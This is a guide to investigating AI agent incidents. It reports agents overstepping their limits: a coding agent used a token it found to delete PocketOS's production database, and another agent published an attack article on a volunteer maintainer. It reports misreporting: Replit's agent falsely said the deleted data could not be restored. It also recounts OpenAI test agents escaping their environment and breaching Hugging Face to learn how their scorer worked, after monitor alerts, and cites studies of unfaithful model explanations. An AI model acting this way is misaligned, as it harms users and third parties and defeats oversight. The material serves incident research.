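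AI Investigations also tells operators to wait before asking the agent to explain its actions, because an early answer would contaminate both the record and their own memory. The agent that deleted the Replit database, for example, wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. The guide recommends that each witness write an account alone, ideally before reading the agent's output. A researcher who arrives weeks later can't arrange this, but can ask in what order things happened.

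### The privacy cost of sharing logs

Because logs can expose secrets and other people's data, Ezell and colleagues propose that the report include only redacted or harmless parts of the log. The company would keep the full log for a limited period, or longer if someone needs to investigate, and show it to investigators on request. Companies could also store logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or making purchases from a user's account, even if nothing has gone wrong.

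This is a reasonable compromise, but it would reduce the privacy of many people who never have an incident, since nobody knows in advance whose log an investigator will need. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. It also acknowledges that incidents are harder to trace when companies collect less data.

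Ezell and colleagues accept that some incidents won't be thoroughly investigated because the customer has a contract under which the company stores nothing. They suggest that strict conditions for getting such a contract could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. That may be right about misuse, but strict conditions would do little to prevent failures that involve no adversary, since a reputable customer's agent can still delete the wrong folder.

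A larger difficulty, which Ezell and colleagues concede, is that the arrangement depends on companies volunteering information. They add that no secure system exists for passing such material between organisations. They expect access to confidential data to stay with a few parties, such as regulators, who may lack the expertise to use it, and they propose partial releases or regular summaries for the public. A university researcher who interviews victims would probably see only these.

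Users who hold their own logs can get round this by opening the log on their own screen and finding the relevant steps while the researcher takes notes. Because the researcher keeps no copy, a court can't demand one from the researcher, but colleagues can't check one either. The user's consent doesn't cover other people whose messages appear on the screen, so the notes should leave out those messages.

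### Why "what context did it lack?" is a leading question

"What context did it lack?" is a useful question for an analyst with a full record. But it leads a witness to assume that something was missing, and with hindsight almost anyone can think of something. Suppose an operator wrote "never touch the live database" and the agent changed it anyway. If asked what the agent lacked, the operator may say that it didn't know which database was live. That answer is a guess, and it blames a missing fact when the agent had a rule and didn't follow it.

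Forms can have the same effect. *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference*, an engineer's blog post, describes an outage after which a colleague filled in the field "Root Cause" by blaming the runbook, the written instructions for dealing with a known fault. The runbook was fine. The agent had read it, matched the symptoms to a different fault and run the wrong recovery script. The team then resolved to tighten the runbook's wording, which the engineer considers useless against the real failure. The engineer proposes a better form, but one of its new fields is "What signal the agent missed", meaning a piece of context that would have changed the agent's conclusion had it been visible. Someone filling this in after the same outage might go looking for a missing signal. (The engineer does provide a separate category for agents that had the right context and tools and still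 produced the wrong plan.)

Context can fail in at least three ways. Suppose an agent deletes the folder named "old" along with the only copy of the research data.

- The context may be absent, if nobody wrote down that this was the only copy. The remedy is to write it down where the agent will read it.
- It may be present but unused. A note in the folder reads "only copy, do not delete", and the agent opened the note before deleting the folder. Another note would probably not help, but a permission that blocks deletion would.
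- It may be false. The note states that a second copy is on the server, but that copy failed in March. The agent acted correctly on what it had, and someone needs to correct the note or check the backups.

When the text of a long session outgrows what the model can take in, the software may replace the earlier part with a summary, which engineers call compaction. The Meta director had told the agent not to act, and the usual explanation for the deleted emails is that compaction dropped this instruction. If so, the model no longer had the instruction when it deleted the emails, rather than having it and failing to follow it. AI Investigations points out that this explanation is the director's own reconstruction and that nobody else has examined it. According to Gruber and Hilgert, OpenClaw's transcripts mark each compaction, so a person with the transcript could at least check whether one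 came before the deletions.

The researcher therefore needs to ask the witness separately what information the agent had, whether it was correct, and whether any other information was relevant. The researcher can sort the answers afterwards. Questions 9 to 11 below cover these points without using the words "lack", "miss" or "ignore".

### A model questionnaire

Ezell and colleagues list the evidence an investigator needs but do not provide interview questions. The questionnaire below was written for this reference, based on their list. Like the critical incident technique, it covers a single event. It also borrows from a reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues, who tell people to describe what the system did without explaining it. They leave questions about causes until the end and let people mark dates and amounts as known, estimated or unknown.

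The invitation should ask people to save what they have and, if it is safe to wait, not to restart, reinstall or tidy up anything before the interview.

1. "Please tell me what happened, from the beginning, in your own words." The interviewer doesn't interrupt or supply any terms.
2. "What was your connection with the agent, and which parts of this did you see yourself?" An outside victim also gets the question "What makes you think that an AI agent was involved?" and skips whatever only the operator could know.
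3. "What did you want the agent to do, and what exactly did you ask for?" The original text is best. Without it, nobody can separate a vague request from one that the agent misread.
4. "When did it start, when did you notice, when did the agent stop, and when were things back to normal?" The last two can be weeks apart. Each date is known, estimated or unknown.
5. "What did the agent do just before the harm, and what did it do next? Please leave the reasons for later."
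6. "Did anyone approve a step or try to stop the agent? What happened then?"
7. "Which accounts, files and tools could the agent use, and which of them did it use?" This can reveal excessive access, a contextual factor.
8. "Which product and model was it, how had you set it up, and had anything changed recently?" A recent update is one of the few hints of a system factor that a user can give.
9. "When the agent took the step that did the harm, what information and instructions did it have? How do you know?"
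10. "Was any of that right, wrong or out of date at the time, as far as you know?"
11. "Does anything else bear on that step? If so, had anyone given it to the agent, and could the agent still see it?"
12. "What effect did this have on you or anyone else, in money, time, data or anything else?" The PocketOS case in the next section shows how to break down an estimate of the cost.
13. "What explanation, if any, did the agent produce, and what had you asked it?" This comes late so that the agent's version doesn't shape the earlier answers.
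14. "What do you think caused it, and what else could explain it?" If the person offers only one explanation, the interviewer can ask what evidence would change their mind.
15. "What records exist, who has them, and what has anyone deleted, restarted or changed since? Which of them could you show me?"

The researcher uses the answers to questions 9 to 11 to classify the context for each relevant fact or rule. Context is missing if nobody gave it to the agent or the agent could no longer see it, unused if it was correct and the agent had it but acted against it, and false if it was wrong and the agent acted on it. One incident can involve all three, and "don't know" should stay a separate answer. The questionnaire doesn't ask whether the agent overlooked a rule, misread it or decided against it, because a user normally can't tell. The agent's written reasoning may help answer that, if the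 user can provide it.

For question 14, the researcher can compare the answer with the five explanations that AI Investigations recommends keeping open: a malfunction, misuse or manipulation by someone else, an agent pursuing an outcome that nobody requested, a mistake by the operator, and a report that is wrong. It is better not to read these out, because a frightened or angry person may choose the most dramatic one.

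Nobody has tested this questionnaire. A researcher could do so by staging harmless failures and controlling whether a fact is absent, present or false in each. Volunteers would run the agents, and the researcher would interview them a week later and check their answers against the logs. Half of the volunteers could be asked "What context did it lack?" instead of questions 9 to 11. Comparing the two groups would show how often this leading question makes people report a rule as missing when the agent had it but didn't use it.

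## PocketOS: a founder's account of a deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The founder, Jer Crane, posted a long account on X the next day, and the database's hosting company published its own account a few days later. Readers can compare Crane's account with that of a vendor he publicly blamed.

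### From the credential error to the recovery

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes away from customers, when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details. It then found an API token (a string of characters that programs use like a password) in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data, and hadn't realised that it could also delete storage.

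The agent used the token to send Railway one command, which deleted a volume, a kind of virtual disk. The volume held production data, the live records the rental firms worked from. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and the volume's backups disappeared from view too.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, and most headlines repeated that number, but it covers only the last step. He doesn't say how long the agent spent finding the token or whether he had set Cursor to run commands without his approval, so it isn't clear how long someone watching would have had to stop the agent.

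Within ten minutes Crane wrote to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. PocketOS restored its service from a backup, but the newest one it could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he posted his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

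Cooper stepped in on Sunday evening, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. He and Crane both told ABC News that Railway then restored the data within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Crane's statements about the old backup and the 30 hours were therefore true when he made them but out of date about a day later.

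### Railway's reply

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He prints the same command as Crane and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the deletion took effect at once. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API were immediate. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

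Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively gives full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one for a single project or environment. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane seems to be wrong on this point, but a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. If the domains belonged to the live site, he would have needed a token for the production environment, and that could presumably have deleted the production volume too. To block this command, Crane needed a token limited by type of operation. The only option on Abdelwahab's list with such detailed permissions is a login system for outside apps.

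They also differ over the backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the backups only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer asks for them. Crane accurately described what a customer could see, but drew the wrong conclusion from it about whether the backups still existed.

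A Railway customer had made much the same mistake by hand eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a request on the company's help forum, the customer admits to deleting the wrong volume, which held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the API's delete command was immediate and permanent. The command was therefore dangerous whether a person or an agent used it. In the PocketOS case, the agent also searched for a token and made a deletion that nobody had asked for.

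Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) notes that its reporter had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Leib asked both for comment. There is therefore no reply from Cursor to Crane's complaint that its advertised safeguards against destructive commands failed here, though Cursor is best placed to explain what those safeguards cover.

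### Grading the evidence

The table below applies this reference's three questions to the case and adds a fourth about the rules the agent had been given. "Strong" means that Crane and Railway agree on a point, or that one of them admits something against their own interest. "Fair" means that the answer depends on one party who was in a position to know. "Weak" means that the answer depends on an inference or on the agent's later explanation.

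| Question | Answer | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the agent doing? | A routine task in staging | Crane | Fair |
| | Using a token it had found on Crane's machine | Crane and Railway | Strong |
| | Deleting the production volume with one command | Crane and Railway | Strong |
| | Trying to fix the credential mismatch | Crane and the agent's explanation | Weak |
| What context did it lack? | That the deletion would reach production | The agent's explanation | Weak |
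| What had it been given? | A rule never to guess | Crane, who showed the rules to an interviewer | Fair |
| | A rule against destructive commands in general | The wording the agent quoted is narrower | Weak |
| What did the incident cost? | About two days without three months of records | Crane and Railway | Strong |
| | Emergency work by PocketOS and its customers | Crane | Fair, with no total |
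| | No permanent loss of data | Railway, and in general terms Crane | Fair |

Crane had reasons to press his case hard, since he was furious with Railway, had contacted lawyers and was inviting reporters to get in touch. Some of his details are inaccurate. He calls Opus 4.6 Anthropic's flagship, but it had lost that position by the middle of April, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. He also complains that Cooper hadn't responded publicly, though he had already quoted Cooper's reply to him on X. Neither error affects the main facts, which Railway confirmed even though they reflected badly on its product.

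Better evidence exists for several of the weaker answers. Crane later spoke with ServiceNow, a business software company. According to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, he showed his rules file, the file with the token, and the session log on camera. ServiceNow sells a product for controlling agents and uses the case to promote it. Its written account describes the log but doesn't quote it. A researcher interviewing Crane would want to see in the log how the original task was worded, what the agent looked up about the volume, and any reasoning it wrote before the command.

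### What the agent didn't know and what it had been told

Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had deleted the volume. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the volume was shared between environments. If so, the missing context was the volume's scope. But the log might show that a settings file wrongly labelled the volume as staging, which would make the context false. Or it might show that Railway's system had returned the word "production" a few steps earlier, in which case the agent had the fact and didn't use it.

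Crane lacked some of the same information. He didn't know how much the token could do, so he couldn't have warned the agent about it. He also didn't know that Railway stored the backups with the volume.

The rules he had given the agent are a case of unused context (information or a rule that an agent has and doesn't act on), but a less clear one than the press reports suggest. According to ServiceNow, the rules file told the agent never to guess and not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. The rule that the agent quoted in its answer is narrower and forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the quoted rule, read literally, didn't cover deleting a volume at Railway. A human colleague would surely have seen that the point of the rule applied even more strongly to a database, and the agent made the same comparison in its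 answer.

The rule against guessing applied here, but it's hard to follow because it gives no test for telling a guess from a reasonable assumption. "Before deleting anything, list what it contains and ask me" would have been easier to follow and to check against the log. But it would still have been only an instruction, and Crane concludes that instructions to a model are advisory and that enforcement has to be in the token and the API.

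### Adding up the cost

An estimate of an agent failure's cost is more reliable if it keeps the parts of the cost separate, because different people hold the evidence for each part. The table covers the parts that apply to PocketOS.

| Part of the cost | What the parties reported | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Data lost for good | None, according to Railway | Zero, with no published check |
| Time without recent data | Friday afternoon to Sunday evening | A little over two days |
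| Time with no service at all | Over before Crane posted on Saturday | None, but under about 30 hours |
| The operator's own work | Crane spent all of Saturday on bookings | At least one working day |
| Work passed on to customers | Emergency manual work at every firm, Crane wrote | None |
| Customers' lost sales | Nothing specific | None |
| Cleaning up billing records | Crane expected it to take weeks | None since the recovery |
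| Lawyers | Crane had contacted them | None |

Neither Crane nor Railway puts a sum of money on any of this. The largest gap is probably the work passed on to the rental firms. They are outside victims, and Crane can report that they were busy but not how much time or money they lost. If 40 firms (an invented number) each spent five hours phoning customers and searching emails, the total would be 200 hours, perhaps ten times what Crane could have worked himself that weekend. An interviewer could get a usable figure by asking Crane how many firms were affected and then asking a handful of them how long they spent.

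Recovering the three months of bookings undid only some of this harm, because people had already spent hours rebuilding them. The recovery may even have created work. The firms were presumably entering new bookings into the old copy of the database from Saturday to Sunday, and someone would have had to merge these with the recovered records. On the other hand, Crane's forecast of weeks of billing repairs assumed that newer customers' accounts no longer existed, so the recovery probably shortened that job a good deal. His forecast should be quoted with its date, as should any estimate made during an incident.

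A researcher could also count the same harm twice by adding the value of all the lost bookings to the hours people spent reconstructing some of them. It is safer to count the hours for whatever people rebuilt and a loss only for what they never got back.

The final damage depended heavily on Railway's decision to search its disaster backups, and other customers can't count on that. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a customer who had accidentally wiped a live database was told that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer then cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same treatment. Crane's post had 4.5 million views in its first 48 hours, according to ServiceNow. That attention may have helped him get his data back, but neither side has confirmed this. Another possible reason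 for the different responses is that a wiped database may be harder to recover than a deleted volume.

### What the "confession" can prove

Crane called the agent's answer a confession, and the word spread with the story. *Bad Vibes* (2026), an opinion post, objects that an agent can't confess and that this one had merely answered a question. That is a fair description of the mechanics. A language model produces text piece by piece from whatever is in its context. It wrote the deletion command from a context containing the task, the files it had opened and the credential error, and wrote the explanation from a different context that included a question about why it had deleted the volume. The explanation is therefore new text, and it could have been equally fluent whether or not it matched the process behind the command.

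Researchers at Anthropic have tested how far such explanations match what happens inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, in which you add the units and carry the one, rather than the process they had traced.

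Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, but it also has gaps. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

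Some evidence points the other way. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted concepts in models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected the planted concept about 20% of the time. So a model's report about itself may occasionally draw on what happened inside it, but a reader can't tell from a single explanation whether it does. None of these studies tested Opus 4.6 or an agent that had just deleted something.

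The agent's answer is still useful because several of its statements can lead a researcher to better evidence. The agent said that Crane never asked it to delete anything and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. A researcher could check both statements against the log, which would show Crane's requests and any pages the agent opened. A researcher could also compare the rule it quoted with the rules file. Its statement that it "guessed" is harder to check because it is about what produced the command, and only reasoning the agent had written beforehand could support it. Its claim to have violated every principle it was given is a judgement, and an exaggerated one if the principle in question concerned git.

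The quoted rule may also help show what was in the agent's context. A long session can lose its early instructions when the software summarises them. If Crane asked his question in the same session, the rule was still in the model's context shortly after the deletion, and probably during it. If he opened a new session, Cursor may have loaded the rules again, and the quotation is no evidence of what the context contained at the time of the deletion. ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane about this on camera. The company's article warns that an agent's explanation may have no causal link to its action. But elsewhere it treats the explanation as proof that the model "understood the rules", which supports ServiceNow's argument that everything except the model was to blame.

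### The Replit agent's false report

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had a similar experience in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted his production database during a code freeze. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, admitted the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said the company was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and chat without changing the code. Replit supplied both the agent and the platform, so one company could answer for the whole failure, whereas responsibility at PocketOS was split among Cursor, Anthropic, Railway and Crane.

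The Replit agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. He later tried it, and it worked. This false claim was more dangerous than a doubtful account of motives, because a person who believes it may give up on data that still exists or overwrite it while rebuilding. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would not have relied on what the agent told him about the deletion.

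The PocketOS agent also described its action as irreversible, but Railway reversed it two days later. The mistake was more understandable in this case, because Railway's own staff had been telling customers the same thing. In both cases, anyone who needed to know whether the data was recoverable had to try restoring it or ask whoever held the backups.

### How the story changed in retelling

Crane had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* described this as a "30-hour outage", as did the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor. Crane contributed to the confusion by introducing his post as a 30-hour timeline of how his business was taken down, but later in the post he wrote that his customers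 were operational again.

The OECD summary also states that the agent acted after "misinterpreting a routine task". Crane reported that the agent met an obstacle and then did something outside the task, not that it misunderstood the task. An analyst working only from the summary would look for an ambiguous instruction and might recommend that users write clearer ones. The monitor also filed the case under real estate, presumably because PocketOS serves "rental" businesses.

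Writers also changed the story of how the agent got access. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, PocketOS allowed the agent to operate with production-level access and used it on live infrastructure. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed a decision to give the agent access to production code, and wrongly reported that the agent had deleted the code rather than data. Crane had already answered critics who said he had given the agent access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he wrote, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age. Crane never gave the agent the token for this task, but the token was in a file the agent could read, and preventing a repeat depends more on what an agent can reach than on what its operator meant to give it.

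The most garbled version came from a conference in Las Vegas where Crane was a guest. On 5 May, more than a week after the recovery, ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, used the incident in his talks there. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, reported that it had happened at "Rabbit OS", that the agent had "gained elevated permissions" and that every backup was gone, but didn't mention that Railway had restored the data. It's unclear whether the wrong name came from the talks or from the reporting, but someone compiling a catalogue from news articles could easily enter PocketOS and Rabbit OS as two incidents.

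Some reports were also accurate at first but became outdated. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, has one from before the restoration, in which the recovery is still expected to take weeks. The Deep Dive reported the restoration but said a three-month gap in the data remained. This contradicts Railway's statement that the customer has all its data, and The Deep Dive seems to have mixed Saturday's situation into Sunday's news.

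Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds* gives the permanent loss as 46 minutes of data, a figure that appears in neither Crane's post nor Railway's. It could be right, since a disaster backup would normally date from some time before the deletion. Clauday also claims that Crane used Cursor only in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until a person approves. If true, this would point to a serious fault in Cursor, but Crane's post mentions Plan Mode only as a feature Cursor advertises and as the source of someone else's incident. A researcher could settle both points by asking Crane when the last recovered booking was made and which mode he was using.

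## Two victims who were not the agent's users

Jer Crane of PocketOS could open his agent's session log, show his rules file and say what the task had been. People harmed by someone else's agent can do none of this. Two such victims gave unusually full accounts in 2026. An agent had attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, in a published article, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In both cases the operator later came forward, so readers can check what the victim had worked out without the operator's help.

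### What Shambaugh could see

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes himself as a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change that would make matplotlib slightly faster. Willison (2026), a programmer who followed the case, thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated. He also noticed that the account's profile had the crab and lobster emoji popular among users of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant.

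Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires any new code to involve a human who understands the change. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it had searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material, and it presented invented details as fact. It later apologised and kept proposing changes to other projects.

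All of this was public and dated. Shambaugh didn't know who ran the agent, which model it used or what was in its SOUL.md, the file that holds an OpenClaw agent's personality and standing instructions. In his first post, he asked for the model and the file and told the operator they could reply anonymously. When he repeated the appeal, he asked anyone claiming to be the operator to prove it by posting a unique key on one of the agent's accounts.

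A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the article eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The pattern does show that software was doing the work, since a person couldn't have kept it up for that long. But someone could still have sent the agent a one-line instruction before the eighth hour, and GitHub's records wouldn't include it.

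### What the operator added

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the article. Shambaugh published the operator's statement, in which they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about its work. When it reported a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the article or reading it beforehand. After the criticism began, they told the agent to act more professionally, but didn't explain why they had kept it running.

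They also shared the SOUL.md file, which called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. The file's "only real rule" began "Don't be an asshole". If that line was there when the agent wrote the article, this is a case of unused context, though not a clear one, because the agent was following other lines in the file. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained no order to attack anyone and no tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

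The agent also lacked some facts that only the maintainers could supply. Shambaugh had prepared the task as an exercise for new programmers, and writing it up took him longer than making the change himself would have. The task was labeled "good first issue", but it's unclear whether the agent had access to a fuller explanation. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to accept from anyone.

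The table compares what Shambaugh inferred before the operator came forward with what he learned afterwards.

| Shambaugh's inference | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent wrote the article | The operator agreed, and the activity data fit | Very probably right |
| Probably nobody told it to | The operator agreed, but showed no logs | Plausible, unverified |
| Fairly ordinary instructions could have led to it | The file was blunter than he had guessed, but did not order an attack | Partly right |
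| Nobody could find out whose computer it ran on | The operator volunteered, and he found a few clues to their location | Mostly right so far |
| Other AI systems might spread falsehoods about him | The news site Ars Technica printed AI-generated quotes that he never wrote | Right, though by another route |

After reading the operator's statement, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person had been posing as an agent. Some of his evidence is stylistic, such as the spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes in the operator's post, where the agent's posts had straight apostrophes. This suggests that the operator didn't write the article, but they could still have asked for it. Deciding between the first two explanations depends heavily on the word of the operator,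 who is anonymous and, as Shambaugh points out, has a reason to play down their part.

The other evidence for the operator's story is weaker than it looks. The agent posted its own copy of SOUL.md, which matched the operator's except that the last few lines were missing. But the operator could also post to the agent's blog, so the two copies aren't independent. The agent could also edit SOUL.md, and the operator didn't know when some of the most combative lines had appeared. The agent had commented that it received guidance only after the incident, but it also claimed to have deployed itself.

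Between two denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". An interviewer could have asked whether they left out a "not". They almost certainly did, but the dispute is about whether they told the agent what to say.

The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no company would have the full picture, so no single company's records are likely to settle the matter. The best remaining evidence is probably in OpenClaw's transcripts on the operator's virtual machine. The transcript of the eight hours before publication would show whether the operator had asked for the article.

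Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the article matters little to the public, because such attacks now take little effort and are hard to trace either way. But the distinction is important for studying how agents fail. If the operator ordered the article, the agent did what it was told and the case is misuse. If not, it's a no-adversary failure, and the remedies would be closer supervision and a rule that the agent may not publish anything about a person without approval.

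### A harm with no invoice

The incident took up Shambaugh's time, but he lost no data and paid no bill. He spent hours on the day of the article writing his first post, so that people who searched for his name would also find his side. He then wrote three more posts, talked to reporters and analysed the agent's activity, but he doesn't give a total for his time.

The damage to his reputation is harder to measure. In his first post he called the attack "ineffectual". The next day he called the article "effective", because about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. Since a victim's view of reputational harm can change this quickly, it needs a date. The fraction is also only his impression of the comments he happened to read. He noticed that people generally took the agent's side when someone had linked directly to its article. A researcher could test this by giving strangers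 either the article or his reply.

Ars Technica did further harm by publishing invented quotes, for which it apologised. The quotes belong in a separate entry because the agent didn't write them, although the site would have had no story to report without the agent.

Shambaugh was also better prepared than most people. He already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists and had time to respond. The same article could have harmed someone else more. To measure this kind of harm, an interviewer could ask how many hours the person spent dealing with the article and whether an employer or colleague has mentioned it, then search for the person's name after a month and again after a year.

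To preserve the evidence, he published the activity data for anyone to download, and when he asked the operator to shut the agent down, he also asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online.

That summer, an agent targeted another maintainer, and this time the agent's operator published a report. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer recognised the attempt and refused, which makes it a near miss. The maintainer alone could presumably have reported only some pushy strangers, but the AI Security Institute could report that the strangers were one agent and that nobody had told it to do this.

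### Four accounts of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with some safeguards turned off. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were involved. OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report. On the same day METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a joint 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). That analysis is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026).

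| Account | Records used | Investigators' access | Questions settled | Limits admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Security data and a log of over 17,000 attacker actions | Its own systems | An AI agent system had reached some internal datasets and credentials; no sign of tampering with public models | Model unknown; effect on customers' data still under review |
| OpenAI, finding of 20 July | Internal alerts, files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face's answers | Its own systems, and contact with Hugging Face | Its agents were the likely source | Preliminary findings |
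| OpenAI, 26 August | Its monitoring and research systems, and the files it had preserved | Its own systems, with outside security advisers | The order of events, the models involved and the earlier warnings | Its process for responding to such incidents still under review |
| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | Over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with written reasoning | Six days at OpenAI, where staff answered questions | How the agents cooperated and why they joined the attack | Some activity missing from the data; AI tools, often unreliable, did much of the analysis |

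### Matching the two companies' records

Hugging Face could date the intrusion, list what the agents had reached and describe its response. It closed the way in, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists, but it gave no figure for the cost. It also correctly inferred from the speed and pattern of the actions that an autonomous agent system was responsible.

The agents came from a leading developer that was running its own models with reduced safeguards for a test. Hugging Face wrongly supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open model with none. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Hugging Face suspected a developer's test.

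In its own investigation, its staff tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models refused because the log was full of attack commands. The staff instead ran an open model on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. A smaller victim might not have the hardware or staff to do this.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an internal alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in its research network. At first there was no sign of a link to the breach. On 20 July, OpenAI says, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and reported that it had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.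 Hugging Face therefore had a clue to the operator's identity, but the two companies made the connection only when they compared their findings.

OpenAI's technical report also covers events that no victim could have known about. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had missed several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents passing messages to one another during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, made some fixes, and resumed the tests on 7 July. These admissions are credible because they embarrass OpenAI. They also show that an operator can hold the relevant logs for weeks without understanding them.

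The victim and the operator each had evidence about both the harm and its cause. On 27 July Hugging Face published a longer timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company reconstructed them from logs that the agents had left on an outside service, according to its account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to 11 to 13 July; Hugging Face's timeline probably starts earlier because it includes preparations that the agents made elsewhere. OpenAI could also add details about the harm, including that the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

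But Hugging Face couldn't have learned the agents' task from its own systems, because the commands in its logs would have looked much the same whether the agents were working for a criminal or being tested on a benchmark.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face offered no motive on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents wanted the solutions to the benchmark and had inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Hugging Face adopted the same explanation in its timeline of 27 July, but cautioned that this was as far as it could infer. OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's analysis, so the timeline did not independently confirm the motive. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

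Wijk and colleagues reached a different view after reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work, rather than by stealing the answers.

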